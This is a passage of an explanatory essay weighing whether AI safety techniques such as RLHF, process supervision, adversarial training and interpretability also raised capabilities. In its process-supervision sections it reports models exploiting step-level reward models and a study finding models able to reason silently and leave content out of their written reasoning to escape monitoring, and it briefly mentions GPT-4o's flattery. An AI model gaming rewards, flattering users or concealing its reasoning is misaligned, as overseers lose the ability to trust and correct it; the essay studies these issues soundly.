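Two critics accepted the gains but doubted that they made the future safer. One argued that safety research can improve capabilities on average without making a safe superintelligence any easier to build than a dangerous one. The other said that RLHF teaches models to avoid actions people can recognise as bad, so it may hide failures that people don't recognise. The essay's defenders agreed with the first critic and replied to the second that, without such training, today's models would explain to anyone how to make anthrax.

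The essay also called OpenAI's o1, a 2024 reasoning model, the strongest evidence so far, assuming that OpenAI had used process supervision. A commenter noted that OpenAI's public documentation neither confirmed nor denied this.

### Who gets the credit for ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by one estimate it had 100 million monthly users two months later. If RLHF made that possible, safety researchers helped start the commercial race in AI, which some of them regard as a disaster.

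Christiano argued in 2023 that RLHF had had little effect on the pace of AI. He wrote that training on good examples worked nearly as well, and that the more valuable RLHF became, the more certain it was that somebody would develop it. He guessed that all his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

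One critic was baffled by this. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT and explained most of ChatGPT's success. He estimated that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of added investment in AI by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft.

The disagreement shrank when Christiano and the critic compared numbers. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at between $200 billion and $500 billion, counting spending inside large companies, so $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Christiano had assumed a much narrower definition of investment and said he could probably accept that figure. He thought releasing ChatGPT had brought advanced AI closer by one to four weeks, while the critic estimated eight to sixteen weeks. Both were guesses about the effect of ChatGPT as a whole, and RLHF accounts for only part of that effect.

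The size of that part depends on how well OpenAI could have done without reinforcement learning. Christiano had seen only modest differences between OpenAI's earlier models text-davinci-002, which was trained to imitate highly rated answers, and text-davinci-003, which was trained with full RLHF. He thought ChatGPT took off mainly because it was easy to access and designed for conversation, at a time when few people had noticed how good language models had become. Others in the discussion objected that the two models may have differed in other ways, such as their training data. The comparison also understates the value of human feedback, because people's ratings determined which answers text-davinci-002 imitated.

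Ouyang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison. About 73 percent of the time, contractors preferred InstructGPT to a model of the same size trained only to imitate human answers. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* similarly reports that models trained on ranked preferences did much better than models trained by imitation, though it tested how well they could tell good outputs from bad ones, not how well they could write. The claim that imitation works "nearly as well" therefore seems too generous, at least as judged by the people who compared the answers.

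Preventing embarrassing answers may have mattered more to companies than producing good ones. Microsoft's Bing chatbot insulted and threatened some users after its release in February 2023. The critic took this as evidence that a chatbot without RLHF was not commercially viable. If he was right, harmlessness training helped AI spread even though it did not raise test scores. But his argument relied on another commenter's guess about how Microsoft had trained the model. A third participant thought Microsoft had done the training badly, since other models without RLHF did not repeat themselves as much.

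Even if ChatGPT depended on RLHF, it might have been built without safety researchers. Christiano said that John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, was a reinforcement learning specialist who had turned to language models after GPT-3, and that he would have done the same or something equally good anyway. The critic replied that Schulman was partly motivated by safety, and wanted an example of RLHF at a company unconnected to Christiano's group. The only other lab the critic could name was Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI employees.

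Google's LaMDA partly meets this challenge. Bai and colleagues describe it as a language model that Google trained on people's ratings to be helpful, accurate and safe in conversation, at roughly the same time as InstructGPT. Google used supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning, so LaMDA isn't an independent discovery of RLHF, and safety was one of its aims. But Ouyang and colleagues cite earlier work by other groups that used human feedback as a reward in translation and dialogue, where the obvious motive is a better product. By 2022, several groups had most of the components of RLHF and good commercial reasons to combine them.

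Another participant argued that Christiano's work on RLHF had achieved nothing for safety if others would have developed the method anyway, and had hastened dangerous technology if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that it matters when people develop a method and what form it takes. He said the participant's reasoning would also imply that scaling up language models had no effect on AI progress, since somebody else would have done that too.

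Without the safety researchers, companies would probably have started by training chatbots on good examples and added reinforcement learning when they found that people preferred the results. Much of the groundwork already existed, so this might have taken them only a year or two longer.

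## Controlled experiments on step-by-step supervision and adversarial training

Researchers can't rerun the history of RLHF without the safety researchers, but they can train the same model in two ways and compare the results. They have done this with process supervision and adversarial training, which also had a safety motive. Process supervision marks each step of a model's reasoning, and adversarial training prepares a model for inputs that someone has altered to fool it. Both have improved performance in some experiments and reduced it or made little difference in others.

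### Marking the steps or the answer

A model rewarded only for its final answer can earn the reward with bad reasoning, because two mistakes may cancel out or a guess may be lucky. Safety researchers worry that a model trained this way could learn strategies that people would reject if they understood them. Process supervision instead rewards reasoning that people have approved. It also has the practical advantage of showing where a mistake is.

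OpenAI's experiment in *Let's Verify Step by Step* worked as follows:

1. A version of GPT-4 without RLHF wrote step-by-step solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition problems for school students.
2. Contractors marked each step as correct, incorrect or neutral, and the training labels stopped at the first mistake. There were 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The team mostly chose solutions with wrong answers that its current reward model rated highly, since these exposed the reward model's errors.
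3. The team trained a process reward model to predict the step labels, and an outcome reward model to predict only whether the final answer was right.
4. GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 new problems. Each reward model chose the solution it rated highest, and a program checked the answer.

The process reward model gives each step a probability $p$ of being correct, and a solution's score is the product of these probabilities:

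$$\text{score} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

Suppose one solution has steps with probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.60, and another has three steps at 0.85. The first has the higher average, but the reward model ranks the second higher because it scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities, which gives 0.59 for the first and 0.61 for the second. A single doubtful step therefore lowers the score sharply, as it should in mathematics. However, multiplying also penalises length, so a solution with ten steps at 0.95 scores only 0.60.

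The team also tried recent exams, with 100 solutions per question. Majority voting, which picks the most common answer and needs no reward model, served as a baseline:

| Test | Process | Outcome | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (500 problems) | 78.2% | 72.4% | 69.6% |
| All new exams (234 questions) | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |
| AP Calculus (45) | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry (60) | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
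| AP Physics (45) | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10/12 (84) | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |

With process supervision, the model solved 29 more MATH problems than with outcome supervision. The individual exams are short, but the process reward model scored highest on all of them. The outcome reward model did worse than a simple vote on all three AP exams.

This comparison was not quite fair because the two reward models were trained on different data. The outcome model's training set was about ten times larger, while the process model's contained many more misleading wrong answers. The team therefore repeated the experiment with smaller models, pretrained with about 200 times less compute. The large process reward model provided labels in place of the contractors, and the small reward models all trained on the same solutions. Some received the large model's label for each step, some received its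 label for the whole solution, and some received only an automatic check of the final answer.

Step labels gave the best results at every size of training set. The large model's verdicts were also noticeably better than answer checks, because it could recognise a right answer reached by wrong reasoning. Some of the advantage of process supervision over answer checking therefore comes from more accurate marking, and the rest comes from knowing where the mistake is. Few cases of safety work improving performance have been tested with such a clean comparison, though the labels came from a model rather than people.

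Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated that using process-based feedback in a verifier improved performance on a mathematics benchmark about as much as an eightfold increase in training compute. The extra training used about 0.001 percent of the original model's training compute. They had little confidence in any single estimate, and they left out human labour, the main expense here. A program can mark the final answers in MATH for almost nothing, but people had to mark the steps. In Leike's terms, process supervision had a negative performance tax and a positive development tax.

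The experiment is weaker evidence about safety. The team did not use either reward model to train GPT-4 by reinforcement learning, so the model that wrote the solutions became neither safer nor more capable. They also graded the chosen solutions only on their final answers and did not measure whether the reasoning was sound or the model more honest. The alignment benefit claimed in the "negative alignment tax" therefore rests on an argument about what process supervision should do. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), limits the claim to mathematics and says it is unknown how widely the results will generalise.

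### An earlier test of the reasoning itself

Six months earlier, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) had measured the quality of the reasoning. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, they used primary-school word problems and, unlike OpenAI, trained the models that wrote the solutions. The training method made little difference to final answers. When reward models chose among solutions, models trained on final answers got 16.6 percent of problems wrong, compared with 14.8 percent for models trained to imitate human solutions.

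The reasoning differed much more. Among solutions with the right answer, 12.4 percent contained a faulty step when reinforcement learning had rewarded final answers directly, compared with 3.8 percent for the best process-based method. These figures are imprecise. They fall to 2.1 and 0.5 percent if a mistake counts only when both human raters found it, and rise to 22.8 and 7.1 percent if one rater was enough.

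Uesato and colleagues also got this benefit from a reward model trained only on final answers. Its judgments agreed better with the human step labels than with the answers it was trained on, and reinforcement learning with such a reward model reduced the faulty solutions to 5.5 percent. Sound reasoning may be the easiest pattern for a reward model to learn in simple arithmetic, but this may not hold for harder problems.

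OpenAI's team attributed its different result to a more capable model, harder problems and much more feedback, with about 80 times as many step labels. The DeepMind result is a less striking performance gain but better evidence of a safety benefit, because it shows more trustworthy reasoning with no apparent loss of accuracy.

### DeepSeek-R1 and checkable answers

In its paper, OpenAI called reinforcement learning the natural next step. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried step-level reward models while developing its reasoning model R1, but abandoned them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists three difficulties: steps are hard to define in general reasoning, their correctness is hard to judge, and the model learns to exploit the reward model, which then needs expensive retraining. DeepSeek gives no figures for these attempts and says they do not show that the approach cannot work.

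DeepSeek did find step-level reward models good at ranking finished answers, which is what OpenAI had tested. Ranking does not change the model that writes the solutions, but reinforcement learning does, and that model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes a model that learned to write its whole solution as a single step, and another that answered "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), the step-level reward kept rising during training while the agent's actual success rate peaked and then fell.

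DeepSeek's alternative was to reward answers that a program could check. It trained a preliminary model, R1-Zero, as follows:

1. The model writes 16 solutions to a question.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known answer, or runs the model's code on a set of tests. It also gives a reward for using the required format.
3. Each solution receives an advantage, which measures how its reward $r_i$ compares with the rest of the group:

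$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

4. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable.

Leaving the format reward aside, suppose four of the 16 answers are right and get a reward of 1, and the others get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is right, its advantage rises to 3.87, so a rare right answer has more influence.

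On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, R1-Zero's average score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. Its solutions grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although DeepSeek had not rewarded either habit. DeepSeek put no constraints on the reasoning because it suspected that human patterns of thought would hold the model back, whereas people who favor process supervision for safety reasons recommend constraining the reasoning.

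This freedom made the reasoning harder to read, and R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the final R1 model, DeepSeek added a reward for staying in one language, which slightly reduced performance. If readable reasoning counts as a safety benefit, that reduction was a small positive alignment tax.

### Was this a verification demand?

DeepSeek concluded that its method needs hard questions, a lot of computing power and a reliable verifier. The method works well in mathematics and programming but is difficult to extend to tasks such as writing, where no simple rule can identify a good answer.

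However, DeepSeek needed checkable answers because it wanted a reward that the model could not easily exploit. Nobody required it to show that R1 was correct, so this need was not a verification demand. The checks applied to training questions and did not guarantee that the finished model would answer new ones correctly.

It is reasonable to credit earlier demands for correctness with producing Lean, the checker AlphaProof learned from. That argument is much less convincing for a program that compares a number with an answer key, since teachers used answer keys long before anyone worried about AI. R1 is therefore good evidence that reliable checking can make AI more capable, but not that a safety or verification demand produced the advance. RLHF may deserve a little of the credit, since DeepSeek's training algorithm simplifies one widely used for RLHF.

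### Step-level rewards in 2026

*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is a later attempt to use step-level feedback without letting the model exploit it. Its method uses the reward model only to find the first error in a failed solution. If a five-step solution goes wrong at step four, answer-only training discourages all five steps. This method gives partial credit for the correct steps before the error and penalises what follows. It can also learn from a question on which every attempt fails, whereas DeepSeek's formula gives no useful signal when all the rewards are equal.

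In a sample of 3,000 failed solutions, 88 percent began with at least one correct step. The team also took 30 competition questions and found eight that a model had failed in all 32 attempts but could solve when it restarted from the correct opening of a failed solution. However, the model made 32 further attempts from each opening, and more attempts alone might have solved some of the eight. The training results are better evidence. Liu and colleagues report higher scores than answer-only training and earlier step-level methods, both with one attempt and with several, although their models had only 4 or 8 billion parameters.

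Other work has delayed the exploitation or avoided it. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trained step-level reward models without human labels. Models still learned to exploit these reward models, but considerably later than with an ordinary step-level reward model. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) used step-level scores to choose an agent's next action. Choosing among nine candidates rather than generating only one raised the success rate from 48.7 to 55.7 percent on TauBench, a test of customer-service agents. As in OpenAI's experiment, the scores were used to select outputs, not to train the model that produced them.

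The advantage may not extend far beyond mathematics. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) notes that most of the evidence for step-level reward models came from mathematics and similar subjects. It compares them with outcome reward models in 14 fields and reports results "contrary to conventional wisdom".

The main goal of these papers is better performance, so people use process supervision even without the original safety demand. That makes it a general advance, but so far a smaller one than training on checkable answers.

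The original safety concern remains. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examines models that reach correct answers to hard science questions by guessing and checking instead of deriving them. It conjectures that answer-only rewards encourage this, because a guess that might succeed always receives more reward on average than giving up. Nobody has yet confirmed this with a training experiment, but it is consistent with the faulty reasoning that Uesato and colleagues found in 2022.

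### Reasoning that is not written down

Process supervision can only reward steps that a model writes. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in December 2026, reported that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model tested could only solve problems that would take about six minutes. The news report also said that recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

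Training that rewards answers is not the only cause of this. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better unwritten reasoning to better pretraining and some changes in model design. Reinforcement learning can instead increase a model's control over what it writes. If these trends continue, people could approve every written step and still miss much of the reasoning. Process supervision might still improve performance, but its safety benefit would shrink.

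### Training against altered pictures

Adversarial training began with a weakness in image classifiers. By changing every pixel of a photograph so slightly that people cannot see the difference, an attacker can make a classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon. The safety demand is that the classifier give the right label even when someone makes the worst possible change of a limited size. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed it like this:

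$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a picture, $y$ is its correct label, $\theta$ is the classifier's parameters, and $L$ measures its error. The attacker adds a change $\delta$ that alters no pixel by more than $\varepsilon$. The inner part of the formula finds the change that causes the largest error, and the outer part adjusts the classifier to minimize the average of that error over the training pictures. In practice, a program searches for a harmful change in several small steps, then trains the classifier on the altered picture. Each search step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so training with a seven-step search takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training.

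Madry and colleagues tested an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. It was right 95.2 percent of the time on unaltered photographs but only 3.5 percent of the time under attack. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 45.8 percent but lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs to 87.3 percent, an alignment tax of 7.9 points.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, explained how such a loss could be unavoidable. In their simplified example, one strong clue points to the correct label 95 percent of the time, while many weak clues, each only slightly better than chance, are together right more than 99 percent of the time. An attacker who can shift every clue a little can reverse all the weak ones but not the strong one, so a classifier that resists the attack must rely on the strong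 clue and accept 95 percent accuracy. They proved that, in this example, a classifier with an ordinary error rate of $\delta$ can be right under attack at most $19\delta$ of the time. With 99 percent ordinary accuracy, that is at most 19 percent.

This trade-off may not be inherent to real photographs. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found in *A Closer Look at Accuracy Versus Robustness* that pictures from different categories in common datasets are further apart than the attacks can move them. A classifier could in principle be both accurate and resistant to the attacks, so much of the lost accuracy may come from current training methods.

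### How the same method can help

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, trained on altered pictures to raise accuracy on normal ones. They suspected that training on altered pictures had lowered accuracy because the two kinds were mixed. Many networks rescale their internal values using the average and spread of the current batch, and altered pictures have different averages from normal ones. Their method, AdvProp, keeps separate rescaling settings for each kind, shares nearly all other parameters, and uses only the settings for normal pictures after training. It raised the accuracy of one large classifier on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, by 0.7 points. A larger version reached 85.5 percent, slightly better than a model trained with 3.5 billion extra Instagram photographs.

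Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found a different benefit in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* They trained classifiers on ImageNet, with and without adversarial training, then adapted them to 12 other image datasets. The adversarially trained classifiers were less accurate on ImageNet but often more accurate after adaptation. The best strength of adversarial training varied between datasets, so a developer would have to try several strengths.

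Adversarial training discourages a classifier from relying on patterns that small changes can disrupt. Some of these patterns help it recognise ordinary pictures from the same source as its training data, so losing them reduces its accuracy on them. The patterns may be less useful for pictures from elsewhere, in which case the classifier adapts better without them. AdvProp recovers the ordinary accuracy by letting the classifier treat ordinary pictures differently from altered ones. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could improve ordinary accuracy when there were few training examples, probably because the altered pictures then acted as extra data.

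AdvProp keeps adversarial training but drops the requirement that the finished classifier resist attack. People who want only better recognition can use it, but its success does not show that secure classifiers are also more accurate.

The loss of accuracy has shrunk since 2018 but has not disappeared. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports about 74 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a standard set of attacks and about 94 percent on unaltered pictures. The best ordinary classifiers exceed 99 percent on unaltered pictures. On ImageNet, Google's CoCa model had surpassed AdvProp's score by 2022, reaching 91.0 percent with far more training data and no adversarial training.

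Researchers might also have found the performance benefit of adversarial training without a demand for security. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2015), one of the first papers on the technique, already presented it as a way to improve accuracy on ordinary inputs. It reduced a classifier's error on handwritten digits from 0.94 to 0.84 percent.

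## Interpretability findings reused to improve models

The effect of an interpretability finding is harder to test than that of a training method, because the finding changes nothing until someone designs a different model in response. The evidence has to come from tracing findings to the designs they influenced and checking what the people involved at each step were trying to achieve.

### Induction heads

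Attention is the part of a language model that moves information between tokens. Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. A head gives every earlier token a weight, then collects information from each in proportion to its weight.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied heads that continue a repeated pattern. They worked at Anthropic, and their motive was safety. They hoped that reverse-engineering models would help people fix current safety problems and anticipate those of more powerful models. Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and, some lines later, "Mrs" again. If each word is one token, the circuit works like this:

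1. In an early layer, a head copies information about each token into the token after it. "Dursley" now carries a record that "Mrs" came before it.
2. When the model reaches the second "Mrs", a head in a later layer looks for tokens that followed an earlier "Mrs" and finds "Dursley". This is the induction head.
3. The induction head makes "Dursley" more probable as the next token.

The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. It can also make predictions worse. A model that had just formed induction heads became less accurate at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" in the opening of a Harry Potter book, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

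Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads produce most in-context learning, a model's improvement at prediction as it reads more of a text. In models with two or more layers, induction heads formed during a short period early in training, when in-context learning also improved sharply. Ordinary one-layer models cannot form induction heads and did not show this improvement, but they did once the team changed their design so that each token could carry information about the one before it. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. The evidence for large models was only correlational.

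### H3 and Hyena

Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. State space models need less computation because they carry forward a fixed-size summary, but in 2022 they were worse at predicting text. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues investigated why. They wanted efficient models and did not present the work as safety research.

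"Hungry Hungry Hippos" tested models on two artificial tasks, citing Olsson and colleagues' argument that the ability to do such tasks accounts for most in-context learning. In associative recall, a model reads a sequence such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a" and must answer "2". In the induction task, it must recall the token that followed a special marker. Attention scored 100 percent on both. Gated State Spaces, an existing state space model, scored 78 percent on recall and 7 percent on induction, where guessing would score 5 percent.

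Fu and colleagues designed a new layer, H3, to supply the missing abilities. It can solve the recall example as follows:

1. When the layer reads "2", its short-term memory still holds "a".
2. The layer multiplies the two signals, which stores "2" because "a" came just before it.
3. A long-term memory keeps the stored value.
4. When "a" appears again, a second multiplication releases "2" as the answer.

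H3 solved both tasks almost perfectly. The team then trained models with about 125 million parameters on ordinary text and measured their perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. A Transformer, the standard design with attention in every layer, scored 20.6.

| Design | No attention layers | Two attention layers |
|---|---|---|
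| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |

Without attention, H3 closed most of the gap with the Transformer, which is good evidence that the recall tasks had revealed a real weakness. The hybrid beat the Transformer, but this is weaker evidence. Gated State Spaces had done badly on both tasks, yet it came within 0.2 of the H3 hybrid once it had two attention layers. Those layers probably provided the recall it lacked, so H3's special design added little to the hybrid.

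In *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023), Poli, Massaroli and colleagues extended H3 and chose test tasks "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability", the reverse-engineering approach that Olsson and colleagues used. At 335 million parameters, a Hyena model matched a Transformer's perplexity with 20 percent less computation. On sequences of 64,000 tokens, the Hyena layer ran 100 times as fast as highly optimised attention.

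Later that year, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), who included some of the designers of H3 and Hyena, found in *Zoology* that both models still lagged behind Transformers. At about 360 million parameters, Hyena scored 10.07 and H3 10.38, against 9.44 for a Transformer (lower is better). That Transformer had recent improvements, which may explain why Hyena no longer matched it. Tokens that required recall made up 6.4 percent of the text but accounted for 82 percent of the average gap. On those tokens, an attention model with 70 million parameters did better than a Hyena model with 1.4 billion.

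The artificial tasks had been too easy because they had only one question per sequence and fewer than 50 different tokens, whereas real text can require several recalls at once from a vocabulary of thousands. Arora and colleagues therefore designed a harder test with many questions per sequence.

That test has lasted better than the H3 and Hyena layers. *MDN* (2026) describes it as highly predictive of how well a model handles language, and *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) uses it to compare newer designs. According to *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026), many released models, including Kimi Linear, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-H, combine layers that need less computation with a smaller number of attention layers. The layers that need less computation are later types, not H3 or Hyena. The survey *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025) credits H3 with first closing most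 of the gap, and describes its fast convolution code as an ancestor of later software. That code came from studying processors, not induction heads.

### What the citations prove

A citation shows that designers knew about a finding and thought it worth crediting. It doesn't show that they would have built something else without it, since people sometimes arrive at a design by trial and error and look for a justification afterwards. A missing citation also proves little, because companies often don't publish their reasons for a design.

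The H3 and Hyena teams cited the induction-heads paper and used recall and induction tasks to choose their designs. AI safety researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan discuss the paper's influence in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, and the designers confirmed that it was a core motivation.

The recall task is older than the induction-heads paper. Fu and colleagues credit it to a 2016 paper on neural networks with short-term memory, and Arora and colleagues trace the study of associative recall to 1969. Olsson and colleagues mainly gave a reason to think this toy task mattered for real language. Arora and colleagues later reached the same conclusion by checking which tokens were predicted badly by models that use less compute, which required no knowledge of circuits. Safety research probably led designers to focus on recall sooner, perhaps by a year or so, but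 they could have found the problem without it.

### Attention sinks

Attention sinks make a useful comparison because researchers discovered and used them with little reference to safety. An attention head scores each earlier token for relevance and turns the scores into weights with the softmax formula:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. The weights always add up to 1, even when no token is relevant. If three earlier tokens each have a score of −4, each still gets a third of the attention.

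Models learn to put this surplus attention where it does little harm, usually on the first token. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, called such tokens attention sinks. In their account, models use the first token because every later token can attend to it, and its meaning hardly matters.

Xiao and colleagues wanted chatbots to run all day without using ever more memory. Keeping only the most recent tokens limits memory use but discards the attention sink, the first few tokens. When the researchers kept only the latest 1,024 tokens of a book, the perplexity of Llama-2-13B rose to 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 brought it down to 5.40. Replacing the first four with line breaks gave 5.60, which shows that the model needed tokens in those positions, regardless of their content.

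With this method, StreamingLLM, models could process 4 million tokens or more without further training. It was up to 22 times as fast as recalculating the recent window for each new token, the only practical alternative that Xiao and colleagues found. It does not improve a model's memory, because the model still loses everything outside the window except the first few tokens.

### Building the sink into the model

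If models need somewhere to put surplus attention, designers can provide it. Xiao and colleagues trained small models with an extra token at the start of every text, and that token alone was then enough to keep the models stable. They also discussed an earlier proposal by Miller to add 1 to the denominator of the softmax formula. With this change, each of the three irrelevant tokens in the example would get 1.7 percent of the attention instead of 33 percent.

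OpenAI used a version of this idea in gpt-oss, two open models it released in 2025. Each head learns its own number $b$:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{b} + \sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Setting $b$ to 0 gives Miller's formula. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) cites both the proposal and the work on attention sinks, and explains that the change lets a head attend to no token. The card does not compare the models with versions that lack this feature, so it shows where the idea came from but not how much it helped. The change did not remove the sinks, which *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) still found on the first token, particularly in the middle layers. That paper suggests that the models use the first token to supply a constant signal, which $b$ cannot carry.

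The Qwen team at Alibaba published much better evidence about performance. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, added a gate that multiplies each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, calculated from the current token. A head can now collect irrelevant information and then discard it. They tested over 30 variants, including these on a model with 15 billion parameters:

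| Version | Attention on first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| Separate gate for each head's output | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| Same gate for all heads | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| Gate on the information before a head collects it | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| Separate gates that cannot close more than halfway | 45.1% | 5.900 |

The best gate added 201 million parameters. Using the same number for extra attention heads lowered perplexity only to 5.953, so the gain did not come from size alone. A smaller gate with 1.6 million parameters lowered perplexity to 5.792.

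Removing the sink does not explain most of the improvement. The gates that could close only halfway left the sink almost intact but produced nearly half of the gain, and the shared gate left much of the sink but produced 85 percent of the gain. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to the gate adding a more flexible calculation between two steps that had previously amounted to one. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that models performed about equally well whether the surplus attention went to the first token or to a built-in substitute.

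The sink may matter more when engineers extend a model to texts longer than those it saw in training. On a long-text benchmark at 32,000 tokens, models scored 79.8 with the gate and 79.5 without it. After an adjustment that extended them to 128,000 tokens, they scored 58.8 with the gate and 31.7 without it. Qiu and colleagues suspect that sinks adapt badly to the adjustment, but acknowledge they have no rigorous explanation.

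The work on attention sinks is stronger evidence than H3 that looking inside networks can improve them. It is poor evidence that safety demands lead to such improvements, because its aims were speed, memory and accuracy. It also suggests that people would study the insides of models even if nobody worried about safety. In this case, safety researchers did the borrowing when *Surgery* (2026) used attention sinks to protect models against further training that would make them harmful.

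### Internal features as rewards

Interpretability researchers also look for features, which are patterns in a network's internal values that correspond to concepts such as whether a statement is true. They can steer a model by strengthening or weakening a feature while the model writes. A more recent idea is to use features during training.

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) applies interpretability findings to hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up. A probe, a small program that reads the model's internal values, picks out claims that may be false. Reinforcement learning then teaches the model to correct claims it is uncertain about, with a reward calculated from the model's internal features. After training, the same features can guide extra computation as the model answers.

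DeepSeek's method of rewarding automatically checkable answers does not work for a biography, and paying people to check every claim is expensive. If the model's internal activations already indicate which claims are doubtful, they offer a cheap substitute for human checking.

If a model is trained by reinforcement learning with rewards from a probe of its internal features, comparing it with the original model cannot show that interpretability caused any improvement. A fairer baseline would use the same reinforcement learning with rewards from a model that sees only the text. Another would skip this training and use the probe only to choose among the original model's answers. Both comparisons should count true claims as well as false ones, because a model can avoid mistakes by saying less. Training on a feature also risks teaching the model to score well on the probe while remaining wrong,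 and the probe could then no longer serve as an independent check.

Fewer false statements would make a model both safer and more useful, so this research could serve a safety aim and produce a general advance at the same time. But customers want accurate answers whether or not they care about safety, and developers have simpler ways to change behaviour. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) recalls when GPT-4o became extremely flattering. People noticed the problem in its answers, and OpenAI fixed it, as far as the public knows without needing to find a circuit, by improving post-training and revising the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives).

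### Whether to publish

H3 alarmed some people in AI safety because it seemed to show that their research was helping to build more capable models. It helped prompt Hobbhahn and Chan to ask in 2023 whether interpretability researchers should publish everything. They answered that it depends on how much a finding advances alignment compared with capability. They recommended showing risky work to a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely. They also warned that a few findings will probably have most of the impact, so a researcher who has published five minor results without harm has learned little about the risk of publishing a major one.

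Far fewer people work on interpretability than on capabilities, so one commenter thought publishing interpretability findings must help safety progress relative to capabilities. Neel Nanda, who works on mechanistic interpretability, wanted a large and thriving field and thought newcomers worried far too much about doing harm. Another argument for openness was that users improve interpretability tools through thousands of small changes, which secrecy would prevent.

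Opponents doubted that anyone could separate progress in safety from progress in capabilities. One compared interpretability to quantum mechanics, which has no separate branches for reactors and bombs. On this view, people who understood a network well enough to align it would also know how to build a better one, and interpretability research has been harmless so far only because it isn't very good yet. Nate Soares wanted researchers to share results freely among themselves but withhold them from everyone else. Stephen Casper pointed out that many methods for making networks easier to interpret reduce their performance, so the alignment tax is usually positive.

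The sceptical view, that interpretability has barely affected performance, came up again in the comments on *Interpretability externalities case study*, a post that presented H3 as a real example of the danger. A co-author of the earlier post, evidently Chan, replied that he knew of no real advance that had come from such work, and none that had lasted as models grew. He cited the "Bitter Lesson", the observation that simple methods with more computing power tend to beat designs based on human insight. Another commenter answered that interpretability had done just as little for alignment, and that far more papers had used it to pursue capability.

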